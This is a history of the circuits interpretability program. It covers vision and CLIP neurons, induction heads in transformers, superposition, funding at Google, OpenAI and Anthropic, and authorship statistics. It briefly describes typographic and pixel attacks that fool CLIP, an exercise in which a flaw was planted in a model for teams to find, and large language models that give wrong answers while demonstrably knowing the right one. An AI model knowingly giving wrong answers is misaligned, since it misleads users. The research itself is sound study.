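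The article on equivariance showed the same pattern in features other than curves. InceptionV1 contains rotated copies of line detectors, versions of some color detectors for different colors, and circle detectors in several sizes. Mirror-image pairs are common in the middle layers. Olah's favorite example was the circuit for dogs' heads, which has one pathway for heads facing left and another for heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other at every step, and a later neuron combines them to respond to a head facing either way.

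Olah and colleagues also tested the idea by training a new network in which they forced half the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. If they had understood the natural families correctly, this network should have developed similar ones. It did, with rotated sets of curve detectors, boundary detectors and fur detectors, although it was terrible at classifying images because nobody had tuned it. They reasonably treat this as a successful prediction, since researchers who mostly look at pictures seldom make predictions that could clearly fail. They also concede that finding the families takes a lot of work and that some members have slightly different wiring, which anyone relying on the symmetry would miss.

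In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) described a feature they had not expected, which countered a possible complaint about the program that people could only recognize features they already expected. Fifteen neurons in the layer mixed3a respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, such as a hummingbird's feathers against a blurred background. Each draws on the same two groups of earlier neurons, one for fine patterns and one for smooth ones, and arranges them at a different angle. The next layer uses the result mainly to find the edges of objects. Of the 20 neurons there with the strongest connections to these detectors, eight help detect boundaries.

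This article also supplied some of the better evidence for universality. Schubert, Voss and colleagues found the same kind of neuron in three networks of different designs: AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet. In these and the network they first studied, it appeared between 29% and 33% of the way through. When they analyzed the weights in AlexNet, ResNet and another Inception model, they again found one component for fine patterns and one for smooth ones. The networks therefore seem to build the feature in the same way, which is stronger evidence than similar-looking pictures, but this is still one simple feature from early layers. After the article came out, Shah still judged universality the most speculative of the program's three claims.

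Three more articles followed in 2021, after Olah had left. *Visualizing Weights* explains how to display the connections between neurons so that people can read them. *Branch Specialization* reports that when a designer splits a layer into parallel branches, related neurons form in the same branch. *Weight Banding* examines horizontal stripes that appear in the final layer of common vision networks.

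### Neurons that respond to words and pictures

InceptionV1 was several years old when the team studied it. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, published in March 2021 with Goh as first author, examined a new model, CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on images with captions. One half of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other half does the same for text. Training pushes the list for an image toward the list for its caption. To classify a photograph, a user writes several possible captions and picks the one whose list is closest to the photograph's.

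The team examined the image half of CLIP with the methods it had used on InceptionV1, mostly feature visualization and collections of photographs that strongly activated each neuron. The early layers looked familiar, which Olah took as more evidence for universality. The late layers looked different, with one neuron responding to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". Another responds to the color yellow and to the words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana" when they appear in an image. Other neurons respond to seasons, emotions, religions and regions of the world. Neuroscientists had found something similar in people, most famously a neuron that responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

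Some neurons had uncomfortable associations. A neuron for immigration also responded to Latin America, and one for terrorism responded to the Middle East. The team also found a simple way to fool CLIP. The model correctly classified a Granny Smith apple, but when someone stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on the apple, it chose "iPod" with near certainty.

Shah objected in the Alignment Newsletter that this didn't show the model had mistaken an apple for an iPod, because the classification setup allowed only one short label and the image contained both an apple and the word "iPod". He later shared evidence that more carefully worded captions made the trick much less effective. His objection is a good one, but it concerns how to interpret the error, and the neurons clearly do respond to written words.

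The article is more like a survey than like the work on curves, because it identifies many features but traces few of the connections that produce them. It also doesn't explain some of CLIP's abilities. CLIP can often tell that a photograph comes from San Francisco, but the researchers found no neuron for the city and no sign that the model combined "California" with "city".

Olah has said that this study needed close access to a state-of-the-art model, which the team had because colleagues at OpenAI made CLIP. Alec Radford, one of CLIP's main developers, co-wrote the article. But OpenAI released smaller versions of CLIP to the public, and outsiders were soon running experiments on them. Stanislav Fort, who didn't co-write the article, raised CLIP's accuracy on small test images from 87.37% to 100% by writing the correct label on each one. He then showed that invisible changes to the pixels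 could override the label. Outside researchers could therefore test a released model fairly quickly, but they would have had to wait for permission to study one that OpenAI hadn't released.

### From 50,000 parameters to hundreds of billions

The curve circuit also showed the program's weakness. It was the largest circuit Olah could point to in 2021, and the biggest language models already had several million times as many parameters. The team had needed months to study ten neurons in an old image classifier, so a critic could fairly ask whether the method would ever work on the systems people were worried about.

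When 80,000 Hours raised the problem, Olah called it a very reasonable concern and the main downside of the approach, but he was optimistic. He said large models look harder to understand than they are, because they may be easier to understand in some respects and repeated patterns such as equivariance can reduce the work by an order of magnitude or more. He also thought society might pay for a lot of human labor to audit a model if the stakes were high enough.

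He also hoped to find structure on a larger scale. A researcher who knew what whole groups of neurons did might be able to concentrate on the parts of a model that mattered for safety, much as a doctor doesn't reason about every cell in the body. Small circuits would be the foundation for this, because claims about them can be checked. In his 2020 slides, he also suggested studying only the differences between an old network and a new one. Goh had unpublished work on this.

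*Curve Detectors* reports that the researchers understood the basics of the curve neurons at first glance, then spent months confirming and extending that understanding. A quick look at each neuron takes much less work than a full investigation, but it misleads when the neuron is polysemantic.

Little evidence supported any of these replies in 2021. The factor of 50 from equivariance doesn't close the gap, because the team had already used it to make sense of the 50,000 parameters. It also came from images, where the same shape appears at every angle. Shah wondered whether language had an equivalent, and what it would be. Large-scale structure was mostly an idea, with *Branch Specialization* and *Weight Banding* as early attempts to find some.

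In 2020, Olah told an audience that nobody yet fully understood any non-trivial neural network. He proposed that researchers understand one completely, however much effort it took, to prove that it could be done. InceptionV1 was the obvious candidate, though the team did not yet understand most of its neurons well.

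## How did Anthropic take up the program in 2021?

Olah left OpenAI in December 2020 and, with several colleagues, started Anthropic, a company that builds large AI models and studies how to make them safe. As a founder he helped decide the company's purpose, whereas at Google and OpenAI he had depended on managers who chose to support his research.

Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI with Olah and heads Anthropic, wrote in a 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, that the founders made interpretability "a central part of the new company's direction" and focused it on language models. He might have exaggerated, since he was writing four years later to urge everyone to invest in interpretability, but Olah had given much the same account at the time. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah said Anthropic was making a "big bet" on interpretability, and called this unusual. He was recruiting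 when he said it, and neither man put a figure on the bet.

Anthropic had 17 staff then and no office. It was a for-profit company whose charter included a mission it could put ahead of shareholder value, and its first large funding round came from individuals, not venture capital firms. Olah said the staff set a single research agenda together instead of each pursuing their own projects. So he still had to persuade people, but they were co-founders and colleagues who had joined a company that planned to work on interpretability, and he did not first have to convince a manager above him.

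### Who did the work

The group's first long paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), appeared in December 2021. It lists 25 authors, all at Anthropic, but the contribution notes credit the theory mainly to Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda, Catherine Olsson and Olah. Olah led the project, supplied the founding ideas and wrote the first draft. Elhage built the main software and trained the small models that the paper analyzes. Olsson studied dozens of neurons and other components one by one, and Nanda worked out much of how the components combine.

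Olah is the only one of the 25 authors who had been on the Clarity team. Cammarata, Goh and Voss are among the many people thanked in the acknowledgments for support, comments and conversations. Anthropic therefore gained one experienced person and a set of methods from the program, but not the rest of the vision group or its unfinished work.

Nanda was early in his career, having graduated from Cambridge and done several research internships before he joined Anthropic, according to AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research. Others had experience building large models. Tom Brown, who helped with the software, was lead author of the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known language model at the time. Jared Kaplan had done leading work on scaling laws, which predict how a model's performance improves as the model grows.

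### Why language models

Anthropic's purpose largely determined what the group would study. Olah told 80,000 Hours that larger and larger models were basically inevitable and that they were qualitatively different from small ones. For example, some of the largest language models gave wrong answers to questions when they demonstrably had the right answer. Nobody could study that in a small model, which struggles to produce a coherent sentence. Olah argued that if the problems that mattered appeared only in large models, safety researchers needed to work alongside the people training them, or they would always be studying systems a year or more out of date.

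Scaling gave Olah another reason. A model's overall error falls smoothly as the model grows, but particular skills, such as some kinds of arithmetic, can appear abruptly. He suspected that a circuit changed suddenly at those points. Finding such circuits might help researchers anticipate what the next model could do.

A company that trains large models in order to study them may speed up the race to build them. Olah sympathized with this objection, but replied that one more company would add little to the race, while access to large models could make safety research many times more effective. His argument depends on that multiplier, which was his own guess.

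Olah had only just switched to language when he gave the interview, and he called himself an amateur in the area. Many of the researchers already studying language models started with a grammatical property, such as whether a word is a noun, and tested whether they could predict it from the numbers inside the model. Others visualized what a model attended to. Olah liked some of this work, but he didn't think any of it had quite explained the mechanism.

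### The software they needed first

InceptionV1 fits easily on one computer, but a large language model may be too big for one graphics processor, or even for one machine with several, so researchers can't inspect it from a programming notebook in the usual way. Elhage wrote a tool called Garcon to solve this. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the tool as about 1,000 lines of code on top of Anthropic's existing systems.

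A researcher starts a server that loads the model across as many processors as it needs, then connects to it from a notebook. The model has named points where the researcher can attach a small program, called a probe. As the model processes a text, the probe can record or replace the numbers at that point. For example, the researcher can set one neuron to zero and compare the results to see what the neuron contributes.

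Recording everything inside a large model would produce too much data, so Garcon saves only what a researcher requests, and can summarize it on the server. To find which text activates each neuron most strongly, the group could run millions of passages through the model and keep only the ten strongest responses per neuron. Elhage and Olsson also built an internal website where colleagues could edit a text and see how the responses changed.

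The interpretability researchers soon used Garcon for nearly all their work, and other teams at Anthropic adopted it too. The researchers published a description of Garcon but not its code, which was too closely tied to the company's own systems. They also released PySvelte, a library for making interactive diagrams. Anthropic supplied the computing cluster and the people to maintain it, who in mid-2021 were still researchers doing the job on the side.

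### Starting with no layers at all

Despite this preparation for large models, Elhage and colleagues began with the simplest transformers, intending to work up. Their models have zero, one or two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3. They said that experiments on large models had informed the theory, so access to such models still mattered, but the published examples don't depend on it.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, and every layer adds its results to that list. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a score for each possible next token.

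With no layers in between, only two steps remain:

scores = W_U × W_E × current token

W_E is the table of weights that turns a token into its list of numbers, and W_U turns that list into scores. This model has no information about earlier words, so at best it can learn which token usually follows which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Larger transformers contain the same direct route from input to output, and it seems to handle leftover word pairs like this.

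### Where a head looks and what it copies

Adding one layer of attention lets the model use earlier words. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, and each head moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Write xᵢ for the list of numbers at position i. To decide how much position i should draw on position j, a head calculates

match(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ)

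The first bracket is called the query and the second the key. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, so the result is large when query and key are similar. A standard function, softmax, then turns the matches into shares, A(i, j), which add up to 1. The head adds the following to the residual stream at position i:

output(i) = A(i, 1) W_O W_V x₁ + A(i, 2) W_O W_V x₂ + …

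The weight tables W_Q and W_K affect only the shares, so they determine which tokens the head attends to, while W_O and W_V determine what it copies from those tokens. Elhage and colleagues call these pairs the QK circuit and the OV circuit, and study them separately. To justify this, they imagine running the model once to save all the shares, then running it again with those shares fixed. The second run computes the scores from the tokens using only multiplication and addition, so people can analyze it exactly.

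This lets researchers express a head's weights as statements about three tokens. If the model has seen token A earlier and is now at token B, the head raises the score of token C. In a one-layer model most heads mainly copy, so C is often A again or a similar token. By the paper's measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying heads. The measure uses eigenvalues to check whether a group of tokens tends to raise its own scores. Elhage and colleagues considered a positive result strong evidence of copying but not proof, because a table can pass the test and still lower the scores of some tokens it ought to copy.

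The separation of the QK and OV circuits also explains one kind of mistake. Suppose a head has learned to complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes it attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at". Its OV circuit then makes "mind" and "bay" more likely, whichever of the two words it attended from. The same head must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Such errors are predictable from the weights, even though they look baffling from the outside. Elhage and colleagues found many of them but didn't measure how much harm they do.

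Anthropic's researchers claimed to understand the one-layer model in the way one understands a huge database. Nothing about its method remains mysterious, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to hold in mind.

### An induction head at work

In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can use what heads in the first have written. The main result was Olah's discovery of the induction head, a second-layer head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "fox" followed "red" last time, the head predicts "fox" when "red" appears again.

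Take the four tokens "red fox saw red". The model has to predict the fifth.

In the first layer, one head always attends to the previous token and adds a record of it at the current position, so the position of "fox" now carries the information "comes after red".

The induction head in the second layer builds its query from the current token, "red". It builds its keys from the records that the first head left, not from the tokens themselves. With invented numbers, a match scores 5 and anything else scores 0:

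| Position | Token | Record from the first layer | Match with "red" | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | none | 0 | under 1% |
| 2 | fox | after "red" | 5 | 98% |
| 3 | saw | after "fox" | 0 | under 1% |
| 4 | red | after "saw" | 0 | under 1% |

The shares come from softmax, which raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each match and divides each result by their total. Here e⁵ is about 148 and e⁰ is 1, so "fox" gets about 148 ÷ 151. The head's OV circuit then copies the token at position 2, which raises the score for "fox".

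A one-layer model can't do this in general, because its keys come only from the tokens themselves. A head can find the earlier "red" but not the word that came after it, so the model has to have learned in training that "fox" is a plausible word to follow "red". An induction head doesn't need to have learned this. When it finds no earlier match, it attends to a marker at the start of the text and has almost no effect.

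Elhage and colleagues used that difference to test the explanation. They fed the model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. Knowledge of English doesn't help with such a text, but the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in the previous repetition. The weights also fit the explanation. In every induction head, the eigenvalues showed strong matching in the circuit that determines where the head attends and strong copying in the other circuit.

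One of the paper's diagrams turned out to be wrong. It was meant to show how much each second-layer head used the output of each first-layer head, but a bug in the group's software made it compute something else. In the corrected version, the induction heads still rely on the previous-token head, but two of them also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. The real circuit is therefore somewhat more complicated than the one described above, and the model's heads interact more than the paper first claimed.

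Elhage and colleagues pointed out that other researchers had already derived the same way of splitting a transformer into separate paths, and claimed its use for reverse engineering as their own contribution. Readers in AI safety were enthusiastic. A commenter on *transformer circuits*, a post about the work on the forum LessWrong, called the research easily the best interpretability work on language models so far. This audience was friendly, but the result deserved some of the praise because the group had found an algorithm in a language model, explained it from the weights, and tested it on text unlike anything in training.

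The model had only two layers, but the group reported similar heads in much larger models in the same paper. It followed up in March 2022 with *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*. On the Transformer Circuits Thread, the website where it publishes its articles, the group describes this second paper as exploring the hypothesis that induction heads are the main mechanism by which language models learn from the text they are given.

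### The layers they left out

An ordinary transformer has multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers between its attention layers. These are layers of neurons much like those in InceptionV1, and they hold about two-thirds of the parameters. Elhage and colleagues removed them from their small models, partly to keep the mathematics simple and partly because they had made so little progress in understanding them. They called this omission a major weakness. They could not fully explain the remaining third of a full model's parameters either, because many attention heads work together with the neurons.

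It was odd for the group to be stuck on neurons, because the circuits program had begun with them and attention heads were the unfamiliar part. The group had reasons to expect the neurons in language models to be interpretable too, and in theory it could trace each one's inputs and its effect on the output. But it first needed to know what the neurons responded to, and it mostly couldn't tell. The main exception was neurons about 5% of the way through a model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

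The group suspected superposition, which the vision researchers had already met when the car feature spread over neurons for dogs. A small example shows why it is so troublesome. Suppose a model has two numbers in which to store three features, and gives each feature a direction:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies each number in the stored pair by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the products, and sets negative results to zero. If only A is present, the sums are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others, so the model recovers A perfectly, and the same is true for B and C. If A and B occur together, the stored pair is (0.5, 0.87), and both read as about 0.5 instead of 1. The model can therefore store three features in two numbers, as long as the features rarely occur together. But the first number rises for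 A and falls for both B and C, so a researcher who looks only at that number can't give it a single meaning.

Large models benefit greatly from using the same numbers in the residual stream to carry the results of many neurons. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has numbers. After 25 layers of a 50-layer model, 100 neurons have added their results for every number available to carry them.

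Olah had described the problem in the 80,000 Hours interview, months before the paper came out. He worried that features might be spread across neurons, so faint in each one that they would be very hard to notice, and he didn't know whether larger models would have more or less of this. According to Amodei, the vast majority of the neurons were an incoherent mixture of words and concepts, and the difficulty "blocked progress for a while".

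The group spent much of 2022 on the problem of neurons that are hard to understand. In June it published *Softmax Linear Units*, which describes a change to how neurons compute their outputs that makes more of them understandable. It also built toy models small enough to show exactly how neurons come to have several meanings. In February 2023 Olah added a note to the 2021 paper that still called the MLP layers the paper's biggest weakness. He also wrote that the group had been relieved to see outside researchers report the same trouble with neurons. Anthropic kept funding the work for more than a year while its researchers could explain only a minor part of any normal language model.

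Progress came from sparse autoencoders, which others later used to find the missing curve detectors. Amodei says Anthropic and others discovered in parallel that the technique also worked on language models. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3%.

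### What the bet had become

Anthropic's commitment has grown a good deal since 2021. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that customers were using. The paper has 27 authors, more than Anthropic's whole staff at the time of Olah's interview, though an author list is only a rough guide to team size. Four of them had also worked on the 2021 paper, and Shan Carter had worked with Olah at Google. In 2025 Amodei set a goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His evidence was encouraging but thin. Anthropic had asked one team to plant a flaw in a model and several others to find it, and some of the teams that succeeded had made good use of interpretability tools. A planted flaw is easier to look for than an unknown one. In the same essay, Amodei bet on a reliable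 way to diagnose even very advanced models only within five to ten years, which means 2030 at the earliest, so the 2027 goal looks more like a target than a forecast.

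## Where did the laboratories' money come from?

Managers or founders at each of Olah's three employers chose to pay for the work, so their support can be called corporate patronage. The term is less accurate about whose money they spent, because OpenAI was still a charity when Olah arrived in 2018, and some of Anthropic's first investors had spent years giving money away to reduce the risks of AI.

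### Google's profits

Google paid for Google Brain's research out of its own income, which came mostly from advertising. The company made billions of dollars in profit in every year that Olah worked there, so the group didn't have to find donors or outside investors. If Dean wanted to keep an intern for longer, he only had to justify it inside the company.

Google also owned its data centers. Fortune (2019) noted that many corporate AI laboratories belonged to companies with huge cloud businesses and so didn't pay market rates for server time, which left a nonprofit at a distinct disadvantage. This mattered a great deal to researchers who trained large models, but less to Olah and his colleagues, who mostly studied an existing network.

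### OpenAI's donors

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. Elon Musk was its biggest initial donor, according to Fortune. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that OpenAI's early assets also included a $10 million loan from Sam Altman, a founding director and now its chief executive. The figures below come from the nonprofit's tax returns, collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*.

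| Year | Donations | Nonprofit's spending | Circuits research at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | Olah still at Google |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | Olah joins OpenAI and begins work on curve detectors |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | *Activation Atlas* |
| 2020 | $2.7 million | $13.0 million | *Zoom In*, Microscope, *Curve Detectors* |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $1.4 million | Last articles from the OpenAI period |

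The nonprofit was in a weaker financial position in 2018 than it appears in the table. According to OpenAI's *Schedule O*, an attachment to that year's tax return, $20 million of the 2018 donations was a gift pledged in 2017. If that gift is counted in 2017, donations fell from about $53 million that year to about $30 million in 2018, well short of 2018 spending. Musk had cut his commitment early in the year and left the board. By December, when Olah had recently joined, the nonprofit's assets exceeded its liabilities by only $2.2 million, about two weeks' spending.

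One large grant came from funders who were explicitly worried about AI. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that it had recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, and most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, lists the grant on its website as part of the work on potential risks from advanced AI.

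Olah was still at Google when Open Philanthropy announced the grant, so it can't have been meant for his team. If Open Philanthropy paid on schedule, though, its payments continued through roughly the team's first two years and ended around the time *Zoom In* appeared. A payment of $10 million would have been about 20% of the donations OpenAI received in 2018 and 30% of those in 2019.

The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it as it liked. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing a broader partnership. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other member, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and for good basic research. Open Philanthropy expected more benefit from this influence than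 from the money. Circuits research fits what Karnofsky said he would encourage, but nothing in the announcement shows that he had any part in hiring Olah or deciding what the Clarity team got.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Olah already knew Amodei and Karnofsky. The donors and researchers interested in AI safety were a small circle, and some of them were later involved with Anthropic.

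### A company controlled by a charity

On March 11, 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a new "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP. Its founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and wanted to offer investors a return without giving up the nonprofit's mission. Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would belong to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. The first investors included Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, so some of the investment also came from charity.

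Most of OpenAI's staff moved to the company, which then employed around 100 people. The two sources of money are hard to separate, as Olah's pay shows. The nonprofit's 2019 tax return, as ProPublica presents it, lists his pay as $286,073 from the nonprofit and $133,485 from related organizations, plus $11,284 in other compensation. About two-thirds of his salary came through the nonprofit, which paid him more that year than anyone else named in the return.

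This doesn't prove that donors paid him, because the company had to reimburse the nonprofit for certain research expenses, according to a note in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020. Such repayments might explain why the 2019 accounts show general salaries and wages of minus $1.26 million. By 2020 the nonprofit had only 11 people on its payroll. Olah is not among the best-paid employees in that year's return, although his 2019 pay would have put him at the top, so the company had probably taken over his salary.

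The nonprofit still counted his team's research as part of its own charitable work. In its 2020 tax return, OpenAI listed four research accomplishments that it had achieved through its control of the company: GPT-3, an image model, a music model and Microscope, a circuits tool. That year, investors in the company probably paid many of the people who built Microscope.

On July 22, 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion in the company and would become its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI intended to license some of its technology to cover its costs, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it. The deal was commercial, and its stated purpose was to build very capable AI. Microsoft (2019) described it as a partnership to develop a computing platform on which OpenAI would create new AI technologies.

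When Microsoft invested in OpenAI, Olah had been there for about a year and had already found the family of curve detectors. *Zoom In* came out eight months later. The investment can't be why OpenAI started the Clarity team, but it probably helped to keep the team going, because donations to the nonprofit had almost stopped by 2020. It may have mattered more for the team's study of CLIP, because OpenAI had to train that model first.

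### Anthropic's first investors

Anthropic was a company from the beginning, and its named early investors were mostly individuals. On May 28, 2021, it announced that it had raised $124 million (Anthropic, 2021). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round. The other named investors were James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

Tallinn had long expressed concern about AI publicly. He had helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, both of which work on threats to humanity. Moskovitz had paid for much of Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, including its grant to OpenAI. The Center for Emerging Risk Research was a philanthropic organization concerned with dangers from new technology. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was better known for wanting the United States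 to stay ahead of China in AI. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* gives McClave's company as Infotech, but less is publicly known about McClave's views.

At least three of the five named investors, including the one who led the round, had declared a concern for AI safety. Anthropic didn't name every investor or say how much each put in, so outsiders can't work out what share of the $124 million came from people with that concern. Even the investors concerned about safety differed from donors, because they bought shares that could make them money.

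Interpretability was part of Anthropic's pitch to investors. In its announcement, Anthropic listed "Circuit-Based Interpretability" and "Multimodal Neurons" among the team's earlier research, and promised to use the money to develop large AI systems that are "steerable, interpretable, and robust". When it raised another $580 million the following year, it cited its progress in reverse-engineering small language models.

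### What did the Clarity team cost?

None of the three laboratories appears to have published what it spent on interpretability. Google didn't report Google Brain's costs separately, and Anthropic was a private company. OpenAI's nonprofit had to file public tax returns, but they don't break down spending by team. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, which reproduces the 2018 return in detail, gives a single total of $46.0 million for all of OpenAI's programs.

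The returns do contain enough to estimate the team's salaries. The team had five members in mid-2020. Olah's pay and benefits in 2019 came to

$286,073 + $133,485 + $11,284 = $430,842

The pay of Olah's four colleagues isn't public. The 2020 return names four other technical employees, whose pay and benefits from the nonprofit and the company together came to about $311,000, $241,000, $194,000 and $160,000, or $906,000 in total. If Olah's colleagues earned the same on average, the team cost about $1.3 million a year.

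| Assumption about the other four | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| All earned as little as the lowest-paid of the four | $431,000 + 4 × $160,000 | $1.1 million |
| They earned the same on average as the four | $431,000 + $906,000 | $1.3 million |
| All earned as much as Olah | 5 × $431,000 | $2.2 million |

Market rates suggest the true figure could be in the upper half of this range. The Independent's *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* reports that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could make $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock at major technology companies. Five people at those rates would cost $1.5 million to $2.5 million. But OpenAI may have paid less than market rates. Its research director, Ilya Sutskever, earned $1.9 million in 2016 and said he had turned down offers worth several times as much.

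The estimate leaves out any company shares the researchers received, along with payroll taxes, offices, administration and computing. It also leaves out people outside the team who helped: former colleagues at other organizations, volunteers in the Slack channel, and the researchers who trained CLIP.

OpenAI's 2018 spending gives a rough way to estimate these other costs. It spent $51.5 million in total, including $15.4 million on pay and benefits, so its total spending was about 3.3 times its pay bill. At that ratio, the Clarity team would have cost between $3.6 million and $7.2 million a year. This is probably too high, because computing for large projects seems to account for most of OpenAI's non-pay spending, and the Clarity team needed much less computing.

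Even so, the team cost little relative to its employers' budgets. Its estimated salaries were about 2% to 4% of what OpenAI spent in 2018. One year of the Open Philanthropy grant would have covered a year of those salaries roughly five to nine times over, and Anthropic's first $124 million would have covered them for more than 50 years. The expensive part of each laboratory's work was building large models, which Microsoft's money and most of Anthropic's budget were meant to pay for.

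### Commercial, charitable and mixed money

Google's money was commercial. OpenAI's was philanthropic when Olah joined, and came partly from a funder that cited the risk from AI as its reason for giving. From March 2019 OpenAI's money was mixed, and by 2020 it was probably mostly investment. Anthropic's first large round was legally an investment, but concern for AI safety motivated several of its investors, so it is fairest to call that mixed too.

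The word "corporate" therefore fits the first year or so at OpenAI badly, and fits Anthropic only with a qualification. "Patronage" fits better. Donors and investors funded whole laboratories, and people inside them decided to give Olah's group a share of the money. No donor or investor is known to have paid specifically for circuits research during these years.

Both companies have changed since then. OpenAI's nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation on October 28, 2025, and its company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated mission, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The foundation oversees the company. At the time of the change, it held about 26% of the company, compared with Microsoft's 27%. Investors' returns are no longer capped. According to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), OpenAI's chair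 has called the foundation "one of the best-resourced philanthropic organizations ever". Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its later investors include Amazon and Google, Olah's first employer in the field.

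## How few people did the program depend on?

The salary estimate for the Clarity team was based on five people in a single year. More people took part between 2017 and 2021. The names on the papers show roughly how many, but not whether the program could have done without any one of them. A better test came in December 2020, when the program's leader left OpenAI and most of his team stayed.

### Fourteen papers

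The main count covers fourteen papers: the three Distill articles that developed the methods, the nine articles of the Circuits thread, the study of CLIP, and Anthropic's first long paper on transformers. It leaves out blog posts, talks, software and the thread's index page. ML Anthology's *Distill 2020* and *Distill 2021* give the bylines for most of the thread's articles. Where a byline doesn't make an author's affiliation clear, the table uses the evidence of their employer closest in date to the paper.

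| Published | Paper | Authors | Where they worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2017 | *Feature Visualization* | Olah, Mordvintsev, Schubert | Google |
| Mar 2018 | *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* | Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson, Carter, Schubert, Ye, Mordvintsev | Google, except Ye (Carnegie Mellon) |
| Mar 2019 | *Activation Atlas* | Carter, Armstrong, Schubert, Johnson, Olah | Google, except Schubert and Olah (OpenAI) |
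| Mar 2020 | *Zoom In* | Olah, Cammarata, Schubert, Goh, Petrov, Carter | OpenAI |
| Apr 2020 | *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* | The same six | OpenAI |
| Jun 2020 | *Curve Detectors* | The same six | OpenAI, though Carter left around this time |
| Dec 2020 | *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* | Olah, Cammarata, Voss, Schubert, Goh | OpenAI, except Schubert (none given) |
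| Jan 2021 | *High-Low Frequency Detectors* | Schubert, Voss, Cammarata, Goh, Olah | OpenAI, except Schubert and Olah |
| Jan 2021 | *Curve Circuits* | Cammarata, Goh, Carter, Voss, Schubert, Olah | OpenAI, except Carter, Schubert and Olah |
| Feb 2021 | *Visualizing Weights* | Voss, Cammarata, Goh, Petrov, Schubert, Egan, Lim, Olah | OpenAI, except Schubert, Egan, Lim and Olah |
| Mar 2021 | *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* | Goh, Cammarata, Voss, Carter, Petrov, Schubert, Radford, Olah | OpenAI, except Carter (Observable), Schubert and Olah |
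| Apr 2021 | *Branch Specialization* | Voss, Goh, Cammarata, Petrov, Schubert, Olah | OpenAI, except Schubert and Olah |
| Apr 2021 | *Weight Banding* | Petrov, Voss, Schubert, Cammarata, Goh, Olah | OpenAI, except Schubert and Olah |
| Dec 2021 | *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* | Elhage, Nanda, Olsson, Olah and 21 others | Anthropic |

The fourteen papers list 102 authors in total, but these are only 39 different people. The last paper, by Elhage and colleagues, distorts both figures. It credits the people who ran Anthropic's computing cluster and trained its models, and 24 of its 25 authors appear on none of the other papers. By contrast, nobody who built InceptionV1 is an author of any of the papers about it.

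Without the Anthropic paper, 77 places remain, and only 15 people fill them. Seven of the 15 did most of the work that bylines record:

| Author | Papers, out of 13 | As first author |
|---|---|---|
| Olah | 13 | 5 |
| Schubert | 13 | 1 |
| Cammarata | 10 | 2 |
| Goh | 10 | 1 |
| Voss | 7 | 2 |
| Carter | 7 | 1 |
| Petrov | 7 | 1 |
| Eight others | 10 places between them | 0 |

These seven people, all of whom worked at OpenAI at some point, fill 67 of the 77 places, or 87%. So for most of its duration, the program was about as big as a university professor's research group.

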